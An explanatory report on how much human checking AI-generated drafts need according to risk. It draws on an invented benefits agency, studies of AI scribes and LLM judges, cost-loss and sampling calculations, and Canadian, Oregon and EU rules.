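# Human checking of AI-generated outputs in proportion to risk: validators, stewards, custodians, auditors and accountability

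## What it means for a person to check an AI output

Human checking of AI outputs means that a person examines what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. An output is anything the system produces for use, such as a draft, a summary, a score, a recommendation or a piece of code. Audit firms, hospitals and public bodies now use language models (AI systems that generate text from patterns learned from large amounts of text) to write first drafts, and they commonly ask a member of staff to look at the draft before it is used. They ask for a closer look when a mistake would do more harm. But a request to look at a draft can mean anything from glancing at the spelling to spending an afternoon with the case file.

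The example throughout is an invented public agency that pays a benefit to people on low earnings. It uses an AI system to turn recordings of internal meetings into notes, draft letters telling claimants what the agency has decided about their money, and draft a published annual report on the benefit, with figures on claims, refusals and waiting times. An error in the meeting notes will probably only annoy a colleague, but one in a letter can leave someone without enough money for rent, and journalists and legislators may repeat a wrong figure from the report for years.

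### What can be wrong with an output

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, sorts the faults of language-model outputs into five kinds in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). The guidance was written for audit firms, but the list applies to the agency with little adjustment.

A hallucination is information that the model has made up, as when a draft report cites a survey of claimants that nobody carried out. An omission is the absence of something that should be there, such as the appeal deadline in a letter that cuts a payment. A distortion misrepresents the meaning, emphasis or implications of real information. If a manager told a meeting that she might clear the backlog by June, and the notes record a commitment to clear it by June, the notes are wrong even though every word traces back to something she said. Faulty reasoning covers conclusions that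 the material does not support, as when a draft report concludes that a new form caused a fall in refusals because they fell in the year the agency introduced it. An inconsistency is a contradiction within one output, or an unexplained departure from earlier ones. For example, a letter might give the start date as 1 June in its first paragraph and 1 July in its table.

Medicine has some well-documented real cases because doctors have adopted "AI scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. Two products wrote up telephone consultations as if they had included a physical examination. In another consultation, the clinician proposed a treatment and then explicitly retracted it, but two products recorded it as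 given. Altogether, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one failure that survived review by a panel of AI models instructed to refute whatever they defensibly could. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 findings in one sample, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another. The scribes had no access to patient records, which real installations often supply. Excluding the invented identities and dates that a record would have prevented, 24.8% of the notes contained at least one failure.

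The five kinds overlap at the edges. The note from one of those telephone calls had a physical-examination section describing a rash that the clinician could not have examined. Fox and colleagues describe this pattern as the patient's history rewritten as examination, which is closer to a distortion, although the result looks like a hallucination. The FRC wrote its list with auditors in mind and has no category for prose that its reader cannot follow, which the agency needs because a letter to a claimant has to be intelligible as well as right. The study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, which concerns AI-written documents for patients leaving hospital, includes such a category. It covers overcomplex terms, ambiguous wording, and simplification so drastic that it makes an instruction vague.

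### Why an omission is harder to find than an invented citation

If the draft report cites the survey that never took place, the person checking it can search for the title and find nothing. She doesn't need to know much about the benefit system to do this. The missing appeal deadline leaves nothing in the letter for her to look up. The letter reads smoothly, and every sentence in it is true. Unless she already knows what such a letter should contain, she has to search the case file to notice the gap, and the source is usually longer than the output.

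The same difficulty arises when a second language model, called an "LLM judge", reads the source and the output and flags problems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) corrected clinical notes against the transcripts, then made flawed copies, 293 with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered. They had eight designs of judge score both the corrected and the flawed versions. Guessing would rank the flawed copy lower 50% of the time. Depending on the design, the judges did so 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered, and 50% to 63% of the time when a fact had been removed.

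Fox and colleagues also tested a judge from their own company's production system. Its instructions said that omissions were not errors, and deleting that exclusion did not help. Listing the facts that the transcript establishes, then checking whether the note contains each one, improved detection somewhat. But the more sensitive of two versions of this procedure still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones.

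The evidence does not show that the asymmetry also holds for people. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite as evidence against it, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients with errors planted in them. They caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. In *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) instead conclude from simulation studies that omissions may be particularly difficult to spot. It is safer to say only that people must do different work to find each kind of error. One lookup can expose an invented citation, but finding an omission requires comparing the output with the source or with a list of what the output must contain.

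In the FRC's worked example of a tool that summarises board minutes, the imaginary audit firm requires its auditor to read the minutes as well as the summary. If the agency applied the same rule to its meeting notes, somebody would have to listen to the recording, which would take a good part of the time the system saved.

### Verification, validation, approval and oversight

People use these four words loosely for "checking", but they name different acts, as an example can show. After a claimant's earnings go up, an AI system drafts a letter telling her that her payment will fall from £412 to £365 a month from 1 June and citing the regulation that requires the change.

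Verification means testing a single claim or figure in an output against a source that the AI did not produce. The officer handling the letter opens the payment record and finds £356, not £365. She looks up the regulation and confirms that it exists and applies. Asking the AI system whether £365 is right would not count. *Verify and Protect Before You Trust* (Tam, 2026), which sets out a protocol for national statistical offices, explains that if the same tool builds both a result and its test, one error can enter both and cancel itself out, so the wrong result passes. Tam ranks a fresh session of the same system as the weakest check, another company's model as better, and something outside AI altogether as best.

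Sources written by people can also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The officer should therefore consult the payment record rather than a colleague's summary of it.

Validation is her judgement, before anyone uses the letter, that this particular letter is correct and fit for its purpose. Verifying each statement is not enough. With the figure corrected, every statement in the letter is true, but the letter is still unfit because it doesn't tell the claimant that she has a month to appeal. Fitness also depends on the reader, so the letter is unfit if the claimant could take it to mean that her benefit has stopped, even though nothing in it is false.

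Approval is the recorded decision to release a particular version. The officer adds the deadline, rereads the letter and records her decision to release version 3. If a colleague then asks the system to make the tone friendlier, the result is version 4, which nobody has approved. An officer can also approve a letter without validating it or even reading it.

Oversight is wider than the other three. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system, in which people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when needed. For example, a team leader at the agency notices that no draft since Tuesday has included the appeal paragraph. She halts the drafting, has staff trace the letters already sent, and asks the technical team what changed. The officer's correction of one letter also counts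 as oversight, but an officer checking letters one at a time is not well placed to see the pattern.

### A sound system can write a wrong letter

Organisations also test AI systems before staff may use them. The FRC calls this certification and applies it to a tool for a particular use, so a tool certified for summarising minutes is not thereby certified for reviewing contracts. Other writers call it validation, which can be confused with the officer's judgement about her letter. Validating a system supports a claim about how it performs in general, whereas the officer validates an output to decide whether a particular letter may go to a particular claimant.

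Suppose the agency tests its system on 500 past cases and 490 of the letters are correct. The agency might reasonably accept that result, provided somebody reads each letter; the FRC, in its board-minutes example, does not require perfect accuracy for certification. If the system writes 10,000 letters a month at the same error rate, about 200 will be wrong, and the officer cannot tell from the test result whether the letter she is reading is one of them.

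A letter can also be wrong without a malfunction. The FRC separates failures of the system from faults in what people feed it, and gives the example of an auditor who uploads last year's outdated memo as context. Similarly, if a caseworker at the agency attaches the wrong year's earnings statement, the claimant gets a wrong figure even though the system performs exactly as it did in testing. Tests run beforehand also cannot cover the instructions that staff will write for themselves on the day.

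The inference also fails in the other direction, because fifty good letters in a row are little evidence of how the system handles a rare case. Sometimes, though, a firm has to rely mostly on how the system performed in testing. In the FRC's second example, an AI tool picks out high-risk contracts for auditors to examine, and no person reviews its classification of each contract.

### Catch rate and escape rate

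Two figures describe how well a check works. The catch rate is the share of harmful errors that the check finds. The escape rate is the share of approved outputs that still contain a harmful error. Because the two rates have different denominators, one can change without the other.

Say that a share *p* of drafts contains one harmful error each, that the check has a catch rate *c*, and that staff correct whatever they find and then release every letter. Then:

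escape rate = *p* × (1 − *c*)

If 50 of every 1,000 drafts contain a harmful error and officers catch 80% of them, ten flawed letters go out, an escape rate of 1%. Suppose the supplier then improves the system until only 10 drafts in 1,000 contain a harmful error. The officers, who now rarely find an error, develop automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants) and catch only half. Five flawed letters go out, and the escape rate falls to 0.5%. An agency that tracked only the escape rate would not know that its checking had become much worse.

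O'Kane and colleagues found that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If those are shares of notes, about one note in thirteen still had a clinically significant error after review. Review helped a great deal, though speech-recognition mistakes may be easier to see than a fluent model's.

Any report of a catch rate should also give the false alarm rate, because an officer who sends back every letter catches every error. One judge design in the omission experiment flagged 42.3% of the notes that had a fact missing, but it also flagged 32.1% of the sound notes, so its catch rate alone would overstate its usefulness.

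Both rates also depend on what counts as a harmful error. In their census of scribes, Fox and colleagues had the same AI model review the same candidate errors under two instructions. It confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The agency therefore has to write down its standard before it counts errors. It also cannot take either rate from the officers' own records, because those records leave out the errors the officers missed. Somebody has to plant known errors or recheck a sample of approved letters more carefully.

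### Four roles and an unsettled vocabulary

The work divides among four roles:

- The validator checks a particular output and can refuse to release it.
- The steward keeps the rules of checking for a given use of AI sound, including how much checking it needs, by what criteria, and with what record of past errors.
- The custodian keeps the systems and records: versions, logs, access and retention.
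- The auditor, who is independent of the other three, tests whether the checking took place and whether it worked.

These are working definitions, and so are those of the four acts. "Steward" and "custodian" come from data management, and "auditor" comes from auditing. "Validator" comes from banking, where model validators examine the bank's models rather than each number a model produces, so this report uses the word differently.

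Usage varies widely elsewhere. Tam applies "verification" to a statistical method and the code that implements it, and "validation" to their fitness in live operation. In the AIM-HEALTH protocol, "clinical validation" includes the treating physician's check of each document. The FRC uses "review" for the examination of final outputs and "oversight" for interventions while an agentic tool (one that carries out several steps by itself) is still running. The New Zealand AI Forum's *Define Human Oversight Points* uses "oversight" for everything from approving each decision to shaping how an organisation uses a system over the years.

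Gaube and colleagues say that the roles in human oversight remain unclear, and existing schemes divide them differently. Tam's scheme has a methodologist, an AI assistant and an auditor. Gaube and colleagues have three layers of oversight, one for single outputs as they appear, one for the system's behaviour over time, and one for compliance with law and contract. Neither scheme contains all four of the roles above. Gaube and colleagues allow one person to fill several roles, which a small agency will find hard to avoid. The auditor is the exception, because an officer who audits her own letters does not provide an independent check.

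## How much checking an output needs

The agency's officers have a fixed number of hours, so checking meeting notes leaves them less time to check letters. The agency therefore has to match its checking to an output's criticality, meaning the harm an error in it would do. It also has to weigh that harm against the time a check takes, and consider what the check is likely to find.

### What makes an error serious

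Severity is how badly an error hurts the person it reaches, so a wrong figure in a letter matters more than one in the meeting notes. The number of people affected matters separately, because a mistake in a standard paragraph reaches everyone who gets a letter rather than a single household. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* gives the example of a biased hiring system that could reject hundreds of qualified candidates "before anyone notices".

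Harm also depends on whether the agency can undo it. The agency can repay a month's shortfall, but it cannot give back a tenancy lost because of it. If its annual report contains an error, it can correct the report but not the newspapers that quoted it. The sooner an output is used, the less time anyone has to step in. If the payment system acts on a letter overnight, an officer who finds the mistake the next morning is too late to stop the cut. Meeting notes may sit unread for a fortnight, which leaves more time to correct them.

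The last component is whether anyone who later reads or uses the output would notice an error. A claimant who knows her wages may spot a wrong earnings figure, but she is much less likely to spot a missing appeal deadline, because she may not know she can appeal.

These components interact, so a moderate error that nobody ever notices can do more harm than a severe one that someone is bound to notice in time. Suppose, with invented figures, that an error in a letter does £25,000 of damage if nobody notices it in time and almost none if somebody does. If it goes unnoticed four times out of five, the expected loss (the average over many such errors) is about £20,000. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads financial documents, bases loss on similar components: severity, the probability of downstream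 use, reversibility and detectability.

How much checking an output needs depends on how it is used, not on the tool that produced it. Suppose an AI system summarises a claimant's phone call and wrongly records that she has moved in with a partner. If an officer keeps the summary as a private reminder to call back, the mistake will probably come out in the next conversation, but if a caseworker cites it as the ground for refusing her claim, she loses her income. Lonkar makes the same point about dates, which may matter little in a search index but a great deal when they set a filing deadline. An agency that gave its summarising tool a single risk rating would check private notes too much or summaries used to refuse claims too little.

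### When a check pays

Let *p* be the probability that a draft contains a harmful error, *L* the loss if that error gets out, *c* the cost of checking one draft, and *d* the catch rate.

If nobody checks, the expected loss per draft is *p* × *L*. If somebody does, the agency pays *c* and still bears the loss from the errors the check misses, which is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is the cheaper course when

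*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *p* × *L*

and subtracting the missed errors from both sides leaves

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

So a check pays when the loss it can expect to prevent is greater than its cost.

The agency's figures here are invented. For a letter, *p* = 0.05, *d* = 0.6, *L* = £20,000 and *c* = £30. The check reduces the expected loss by 0.05 × 0.6 × £20,000 = £600 and costs £30 of an officer's time. For a meeting note, *p* and *d* are the same, but *L* = £100 and *c* = £5. The check reduces the expected loss by only £3, which is less than it costs.

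The formula is most useful when the saving and the cost are far apart, because the agency does not know any of these numbers exactly. For the letter, the saving is twenty times the cost, so the check would still break even if errors were ten times rarer and the officer were half as good at finding them. For the note, checking would become worthwhile if *L* were above £167, and the agency's estimate could easily be wrong by that much.

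A costly check can still be worth making. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a proposed framework for teams that work with AI, observes that a system can write a twenty-page report in seconds, but checking it takes hours of work by the skilled people whose time the system was supposed to save. Bara has not tested the framework in the field, but the agency's annual report fits this description. Suppose there is an even chance that the draft contains a harmful error, that such an error would do £500,000 of damage, and that forty hours of an analyst's time would cost £2,000 and catch 60% of such errors. The check would prevent £150,000 of damage on average.

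*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives a simpler version of this rule, the cost-loss model, and cites work on it going back to 1977. In that model, review removes the whole loss, so it is worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds *c* divided by *L*. Lonkar allows for errors that survive review and reaches the condition above in different symbols. He also concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field in a document, because the consequences of errors, the costs of review and the skill of reviewers differ.

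The formula leaves out the harm that a checker can do. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) counts losses from the reviewer's false alarms as well as misses, which can change the answer. If the officer wrongly "corrected" 3% of the sound letters, and each of those changes also did £20,000 of harm, the expected loss would be 0.95 × 0.03 × £20,000 = £570 per letter. That would cancel the check's entire gain after subtracting her £30.

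The agency can also change *c* and *d* by organising the work differently. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated checks on US food benefits before states issue them. It assumed that a reviewer who searches one part of a case takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there. It also assumed that a reviewer who follows up a specific discrepancy flagged by an AI tool takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. At the assumed $40 an hour, the first check costs about $6.67 and the second about $3.33.

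In 25 jurisdictions in a simulation, reviewers could bring payment errors below a federal penalty threshold using either statistical risk scores alone or risk scores with AI flags. Using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much at the median. That ratio depends on assumed catch rates, and Chohlas-Wood calls it an open question whether AI can find these errors reliably enough. The simulation also assumes that AI cannot flag income from a job the applicant never disclosed, because the file contains no trace of it. An officer who reads only the file will catch almost none of these errors either, however long she spends on it.

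### How long to look, and at which outputs

An officer who has decided to check a letter must also decide when to stop. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search with diminishing returns. If finding an existing error takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ). In the paper's example, κ is 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10 minutes, and dealing with one that is missed takes 600. Checking then saves time on average only if more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts are wrong. If 5% are wrong, the best time to spend checking each draft is about nine minutes, according to the paper's formula.

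In the model, a checker who knows the drafts' true error rate lets errors through at a rate of 0.85% until the drafts' own rate falls below that, because better drafts justify less time on each one. Until then, a better system would make the agency's letters quicker to produce but no more accurate. Lijo reports that this exact result does not hold when the chance of finding an error follows a different curve.

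His result about misplaced trust also holds more generally. A person who overestimates the quality of the drafts will never check them for longer, and will usually check less and let more errors through. With the same numbers, someone who underestimates a high error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes of working time per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. Someone who overestimates the rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes overall. Lijo also tested this on an AI reviewer checking briefs with nine figures each. When he told it that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When he told it the true rate, it let none through. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it does not show how far people would behave the same way.

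To read only the doubtful letters closely, the agency needs some sign of which ones are doubtful. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested six kinds of financial document work across 72 combinations of task, model and set-up. When a tool stated no confidence in its answers, reviewers had no basis for skipping any and had to inspect them all. Requiring the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence cut the share inspected to 49%, and kept the remaining errors within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 cases. The study is small, and the result may not carry over to the agency's prose. When the tools summarised real fund documents, their stated confidence separated right from wrong barely better than chance.

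If the agency lacks time for every worthwhile check, it should start with those that save the most. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* shows that, for a fixed number of reviews, this policy gives the lowest total cost. A long check on one letter takes up paid staff time and may also delay another claimant's money, a risk that Chohlas-Wood raises about food benefits too. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), reviewers' time becomes more valuable as work piles up, so an error has to look more likely before a check is worthwhile. The agency will therefore check a smaller share of its letters in the busiest months unless it adds staff or drafts fewer letters.

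### The value of a second reviewer

After the first officer's check, 5% × 0.4 = 2% of letters still contain a harmful error, which leaves an expected loss of £400 per letter. A second officer's check also costs £30 per letter. If she catches half of the remaining errors, her check saves £200 per letter and is well worth the cost. If she tends to miss the same kinds of error as the first officer and catches only a twentieth of those remaining, it saves £20, which is less than it costs.

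The second officer's own catch rate does not show which case applies. Suppose 100 letters contain harmful errors and each officer, working alone, would catch 60. If 58 of those are the same letters, the second officer adds only two of the 40 that the first one missed. That could easily happen if both trained together and work from a checklist that omits the appeal deadline. If their misses were unrelated, she would catch 60% of the 40, or 24.

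A second reader can also make the first less careful. Suppose the first officer relaxes because a colleague will also read the letter, and her catch rate drops to 20%. If the colleague catches half of the errors she misses, together they catch 60%, and the agency is paying two officers to catch what one caught before. It would probably do better to give the second officer a different task, such as comparing the amount with the payment record, while the first checks that the letter makes sense.

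### What a clean sample proves

The agency can thoroughly check a random sample of meeting notes instead of checking every one. Suppose it checks 300 and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of drawing 300 error-free notes would be (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the agency can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

The shortcut, which statisticians call the rule of three, is to divide three by the number of outputs in the sample. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of operations. An error rate just under 1% would mean nearly 1,000 errors in 100,000 outputs. The agency might accept 1,000 faulty meeting notes if each did £100 of harm, but 1,000 faulty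 letters at £20,000 each would do £20 million of harm.

With the figures above, checking a letter is worth its cost as long as *p* is greater than £30 ÷ (0.6 × £20,000), or 0.25%. To justify ending the checks, the agency would need to show that the rate is lower than that, which would take about 1,200 sampled letters with no harmful errors. Lijo does the same calculation for his 0.85% threshold and gets 352 drafts.

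The rule of three assumes that the sample check finds every error in the outputs checked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads "zero events" to ask how thorough the search was. If the agency's check finds only 60% of errors, it can conclude from 300 clean notes only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. The outputs must also be independent. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier's template may not be, and the agency could likewise learn little about its other letters by checking 300 built on the same template. Sampling also doesn't protect people whose letters aren't checked.

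### Hard cases for checking by risk

Small errors can add up to a large loss when the same one recurs across many outputs. Volume alone does not make meeting notes worth checking, since checking 100,000 of them would save £300,000 and cost £500,000. But suppose the system rounds every award down, so that 100,000 claimants each lose £3 a month, or £36 a year. A £30 check that catches 60% of errors would save only £21.60 per letter, even if the officer knew that every letter was wrong. Together, though, the claimants lose £3.6 million a year. The agency therefore has to treat that total as a single loss and look for the error separately from its checks on individual letters. Comparing twenty awards with the payment rules would cost about £600 and would probably expose it.

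Risks that are tolerable individually can also be too great in combination. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) presents a protocol for deciding whether to automate a job. It scores four risks from 0 to 1 and requires each to stay below 0.70. A job that scores 0.65 on all four would pass that test, so the protocol also sets a limit of 0.60 on the weighted average. The agency could likewise cap the total harm it expects from everything it leaves unchecked. It would have to set that cap by judgment, and the paper describes its own weights as an expert configuration.

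A low-criticality output can also be used later in a high-stakes decision. For example, the summary of the phone call might go into the claimant's file as a reminder, and six months later a caseworker who has never spoken to her might use it to refuse her claim. Criticality depends on the use, so the new use needs a new check. The agency can mark such summaries as unchecked, but if it has deleted the recording, the caseworker has nothing to check the summary against. The agency can instead include the chance of reuse in *L* from the start. If a summary normally has the same figures as a meeting note, but an error in one that supports a refusal costs £20,000, the £5 check is worth its cost when more than about one summary in 300 is used that way. In its guidance, the Australian Government similarly asks organisations to consider how systems "could be reused, combined or misused over time".

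Rare catastrophes are harder to assess, because nobody knows *p*. Suppose a letter that reveals a claimant's new address to a violent former partner causes a loss valued at £5 million. The ordinary £30 check would be worth its cost for this reason alone if the error occurred more than once in 100,000 letters. To rule out that rate by sampling, the agency would need about 300,000 letters without the error. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit from the rule of three as a cautious estimate of *p* can backfire in later decisions. For example, a use with 60 error-free samples has an upper limit of 5% and a use with 3,000 has one of 0.1%, so an agency that ranked such uses by their limits would send its officers to whichever it had sampled least.

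A cheap check aimed at the particular disaster avoids most of this. If comparing the address on the letter with the current record costs 50p and catches 90% of such errors, the check is worth its cost unless the errors are rarer than one in nine million. The agency can decide that without a good estimate of *p*. Where no such check exists, it may have to keep AI out of that use. The Australian Government guidance tells organisations to document uses whose risk they consider unacceptable.

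The objection about harms to rights is the most serious because it concerns *L* itself. The agency chooses the figure, but the claimant bears most of the loss. If the agency counts only complaints and compensation, *L* will be smallest for people who don't know how to complain. Even an accurate figure for rent and debt would leave out the wrong done to someone who loses a hearing because nobody told her she could have one. Lonkar would express losses in money only where evidence supports the estimate, and would otherwise report severity classes and how often errors occur in each.

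Lonkar also sets separate limits for critical errors, which a high score elsewhere cannot offset, because a good average can hide a critical failure. Suppose the agency scores its drafting systems on ten equally weighted features. A system that always omits the appeal deadline but gets the other nine right every time scores 90%, higher than one that gets each feature right 85% of the time.

For the agency, that means setting minimum checks that apply whatever *p* × *d* × *L* comes to. Before any letter that cuts or refuses a payment goes out, an officer verifies the amount, the regulation and the appeal deadline against their sources. The calculation can only add to these checks. The objection is therefore partly right, since somebody has to decide, without a formula, which rights the minimum protects. At three minutes a letter, checking 10,000 letters a month takes 500 hours, and every item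 the agency adds to the minimum leaves officers less time for other checks.

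## Rules that tie checking to risk

The agency is unlikely to set all its minimum checks itself, because governments and regulators have begun to write rules on how much human checking a use of AI needs. They agree that riskier uses need more checking. In a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions, the EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, asks for formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter approaches where the risk is lower. That is too general for an officer checking a letter, who needs to know which risk class it belongs to and what she has to do with it.

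Five schemes tie checking to risk in different ways. Canada's federal government scores each project with a questionnaire. The US state of Oregon separates internal work that doesn't affect people's rights from higher-risk uses. The EU's AI Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, and a draft EU annex on medicines manufacturing separates critical uses from the rest. The UK's Financial Reporting Council sets no risk classes and leaves audit firms to judge how much confidence an output needs. None of the five calls for a calculation of whether a check would prevent more loss than it costs.

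### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments that use automated systems to make administrative decisions or help officers make them. An administrative decision is one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as granting or refusing a benefit. Departments classify the system as a whole, not each output.

It does this with a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, in which 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points. A project that scores up to 25% of these points is at Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high). Another 41 questions cover what the department is doing about the risks, such as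 consultations, audit trails and privacy measures. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points for these questions takes 15% off its risk score.

That deduction can affect whether a person must make the final decision. Suppose the agency's system works out a claimant's new award as well as drafting the letter, and scores 95 risk points, which is 56% of the maximum, or Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the agency could reduce the score to about 81, which is 48%, or Level II. The directive has traditionally required a human final decision only from Level III upwards, so good consultations and audit trails could remove that requirement.

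The score also measures much more than the harm an error would do. Of the 169 points, 52 come from questions about impact, 8 from a single question about the type of decision, and 55 from questions about data. A system that scored the maximum for impact and decision type, and nothing elsewhere, would reach only 36%, which is Level II. A real system with such severe effects would probably score points in other areas, but it would need about 26 more to reach Level III.

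A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. As a result, a department that knows little about its supplier's model may end up at a lower level than one that has investigated it.

Peer review partly guards against this. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, experts first check the department's answers and don't continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. Projects at Levels II and III need at least one expert, and Level IV projects need at least two experts and at least two independent reports. Level I projects need no peer review, so a project rated Level I because nobody knew the answers also avoids the review that might have exposed the gaps.

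The experts then examine the system's data, fairness, privacy, security and readiness for use, and the guide suggests allowing one to three months for this. They do not have to reproduce the system's outputs, and they finish before the first real claimant receives a letter. Peer review is therefore much closer to certifying a tool than to validating an output.

Appendix C of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets rules for human involvement in individual decisions. Under the earlier version, a system could decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, the process needed specific points for human intervention, and a person had to make the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft from the directive's fourth review,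 kept the requirement for a human final decision. It also proposed that people take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system even where it decides alone. Where a person makes the final decision, people would also have to review the system's decisions or recommendations for "accuracy and appropriateness".

The draft also introduced requirements for senior approval for the system to operate, notice to clients and training at Level I, where the earlier version required none of these. Departments would have to record complaints, unexpected impacts and every time a person overrode the system, and use those records to correct faults. The draft also removed an option to publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts.

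The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the government adopted an amended directive on 24 June 2025, and lists stronger senior accountability, testing and monitoring among the improvements. The section numbers in the government's current guides differ from the draft's, so the adopted text is not identical and the draft can't be relied on for exact wording. According to the current questionnaire page, human involvement still increases with the level.

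Before these changes, requirements at the lowest level could be light. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that manages the workload of employment insurance claims record a score of 30 and Level 1, which meant that the tool required no peer review and no notice to clients.

Even at the highest levels, the draft leaves much to departments' judgement. Officers would have to review recommendations for accuracy, but a department could decide which sources they consult, how long they take and how many errors they are expected to find.

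### Oregon's list of facts

The State of Oregon's two-page *Human in the loop documentation* (June 2026) is about the person who has an output to release. Review is complete when a responsible individual confirms that the output is factually correct and appropriate for use, and that they are willing to stand behind it. This confirmation includes approval of release, so the document treats validation and approval as one act.

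It gives most of its detail for low-risk uses, which are internal and do not affect anyone's rights. The reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong, including names, dates, amounts, thresholds, policy references, citations, and any conclusions or recommendations. For the agency's meeting notes, someone who attended could confirm that they give the right deadline, name the right person for each task and record the decisions actually made. That takes a few minutes, whereas listening to the whole recording could take an hour.

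The list's weakness, though, is that it includes only things a reviewer can find in the output. She can check every date in the notes and still not discover that they leave out a colleague's objection. Someone who attended may remember the objection, but the document does not require the reviewer to have been there.

For repetitive work, such as using AI to turn scanned pages into text, checking a sample may be enough. The document doesn't specify a sample size or an error rate above which an agency should check everything. An agency could therefore say it had sampled after checking either ten outputs or 300, although it would learn far more from checking 300.

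Oregon also accepts existing sign-offs, such as sending a document, giving an approval or closing a ticket, as records of review in many cases. An agency adds a review log only if it considers one appropriate. This is sensible for meeting notes, since a separate form for each set might take longer than the check. But a record that someone sent a document does not show whether they compared its figures with anything.

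Before releasing an output, the reviewer should be able to say honestly that she is responsible for it, and "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that." Asking herself this may prompt her to take a second look, but it tests her confidence, and a reviewer affected by automation bias will be confident in a wrong output. Whether she should bear the blame is a separate question. Her own comfort also seems a poor reason to release a letter that cuts somebody's payment, since the claimant would bear most of the loss from a mistake.

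The document's only sentence of instructions for higher-risk uses requires staff to identify risks and human review requirements in more detail, with concrete mitigations and safeguards. It does not list facts to verify, require a second reviewer or limit sampling for these uses. This is defensible, because low-risk uses are common and similar enough for a standard rule, whereas a risky use may need its own rules, but it leaves the least guidance for the uses where an error would do the most harm.

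### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, sets extensive duties, including human oversight, for those it calls high-risk, and requires disclosure for some others. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include public authorities' use of AI to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

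The agency's system would probably be on that list if it worked out whose payment should be reduced, but probably not if it only wrote up a decision an officer had already made. Article 6 also exempts some systems that would otherwise be on the list, such as those that do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for an assessment, provided they do not materially influence the decision. Systems that profile people do not qualify for the exemption.

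Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The oversight measures must be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its outputs correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. Article 14 does not generally require anyone to check every output, and it does not specify what commensurate oversight of a benefit decision would involve.

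It is much more specific about remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a railway station with a database). Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

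Checking separately matters because someone who already knows a colleague's answer may simply agree with it. Two people who check separately can still make the same mistake if they compare the same blurred photograph with the same database entry. The Act doesn't require them to use different evidence, so the second check may add less than such a strict rule suggests.

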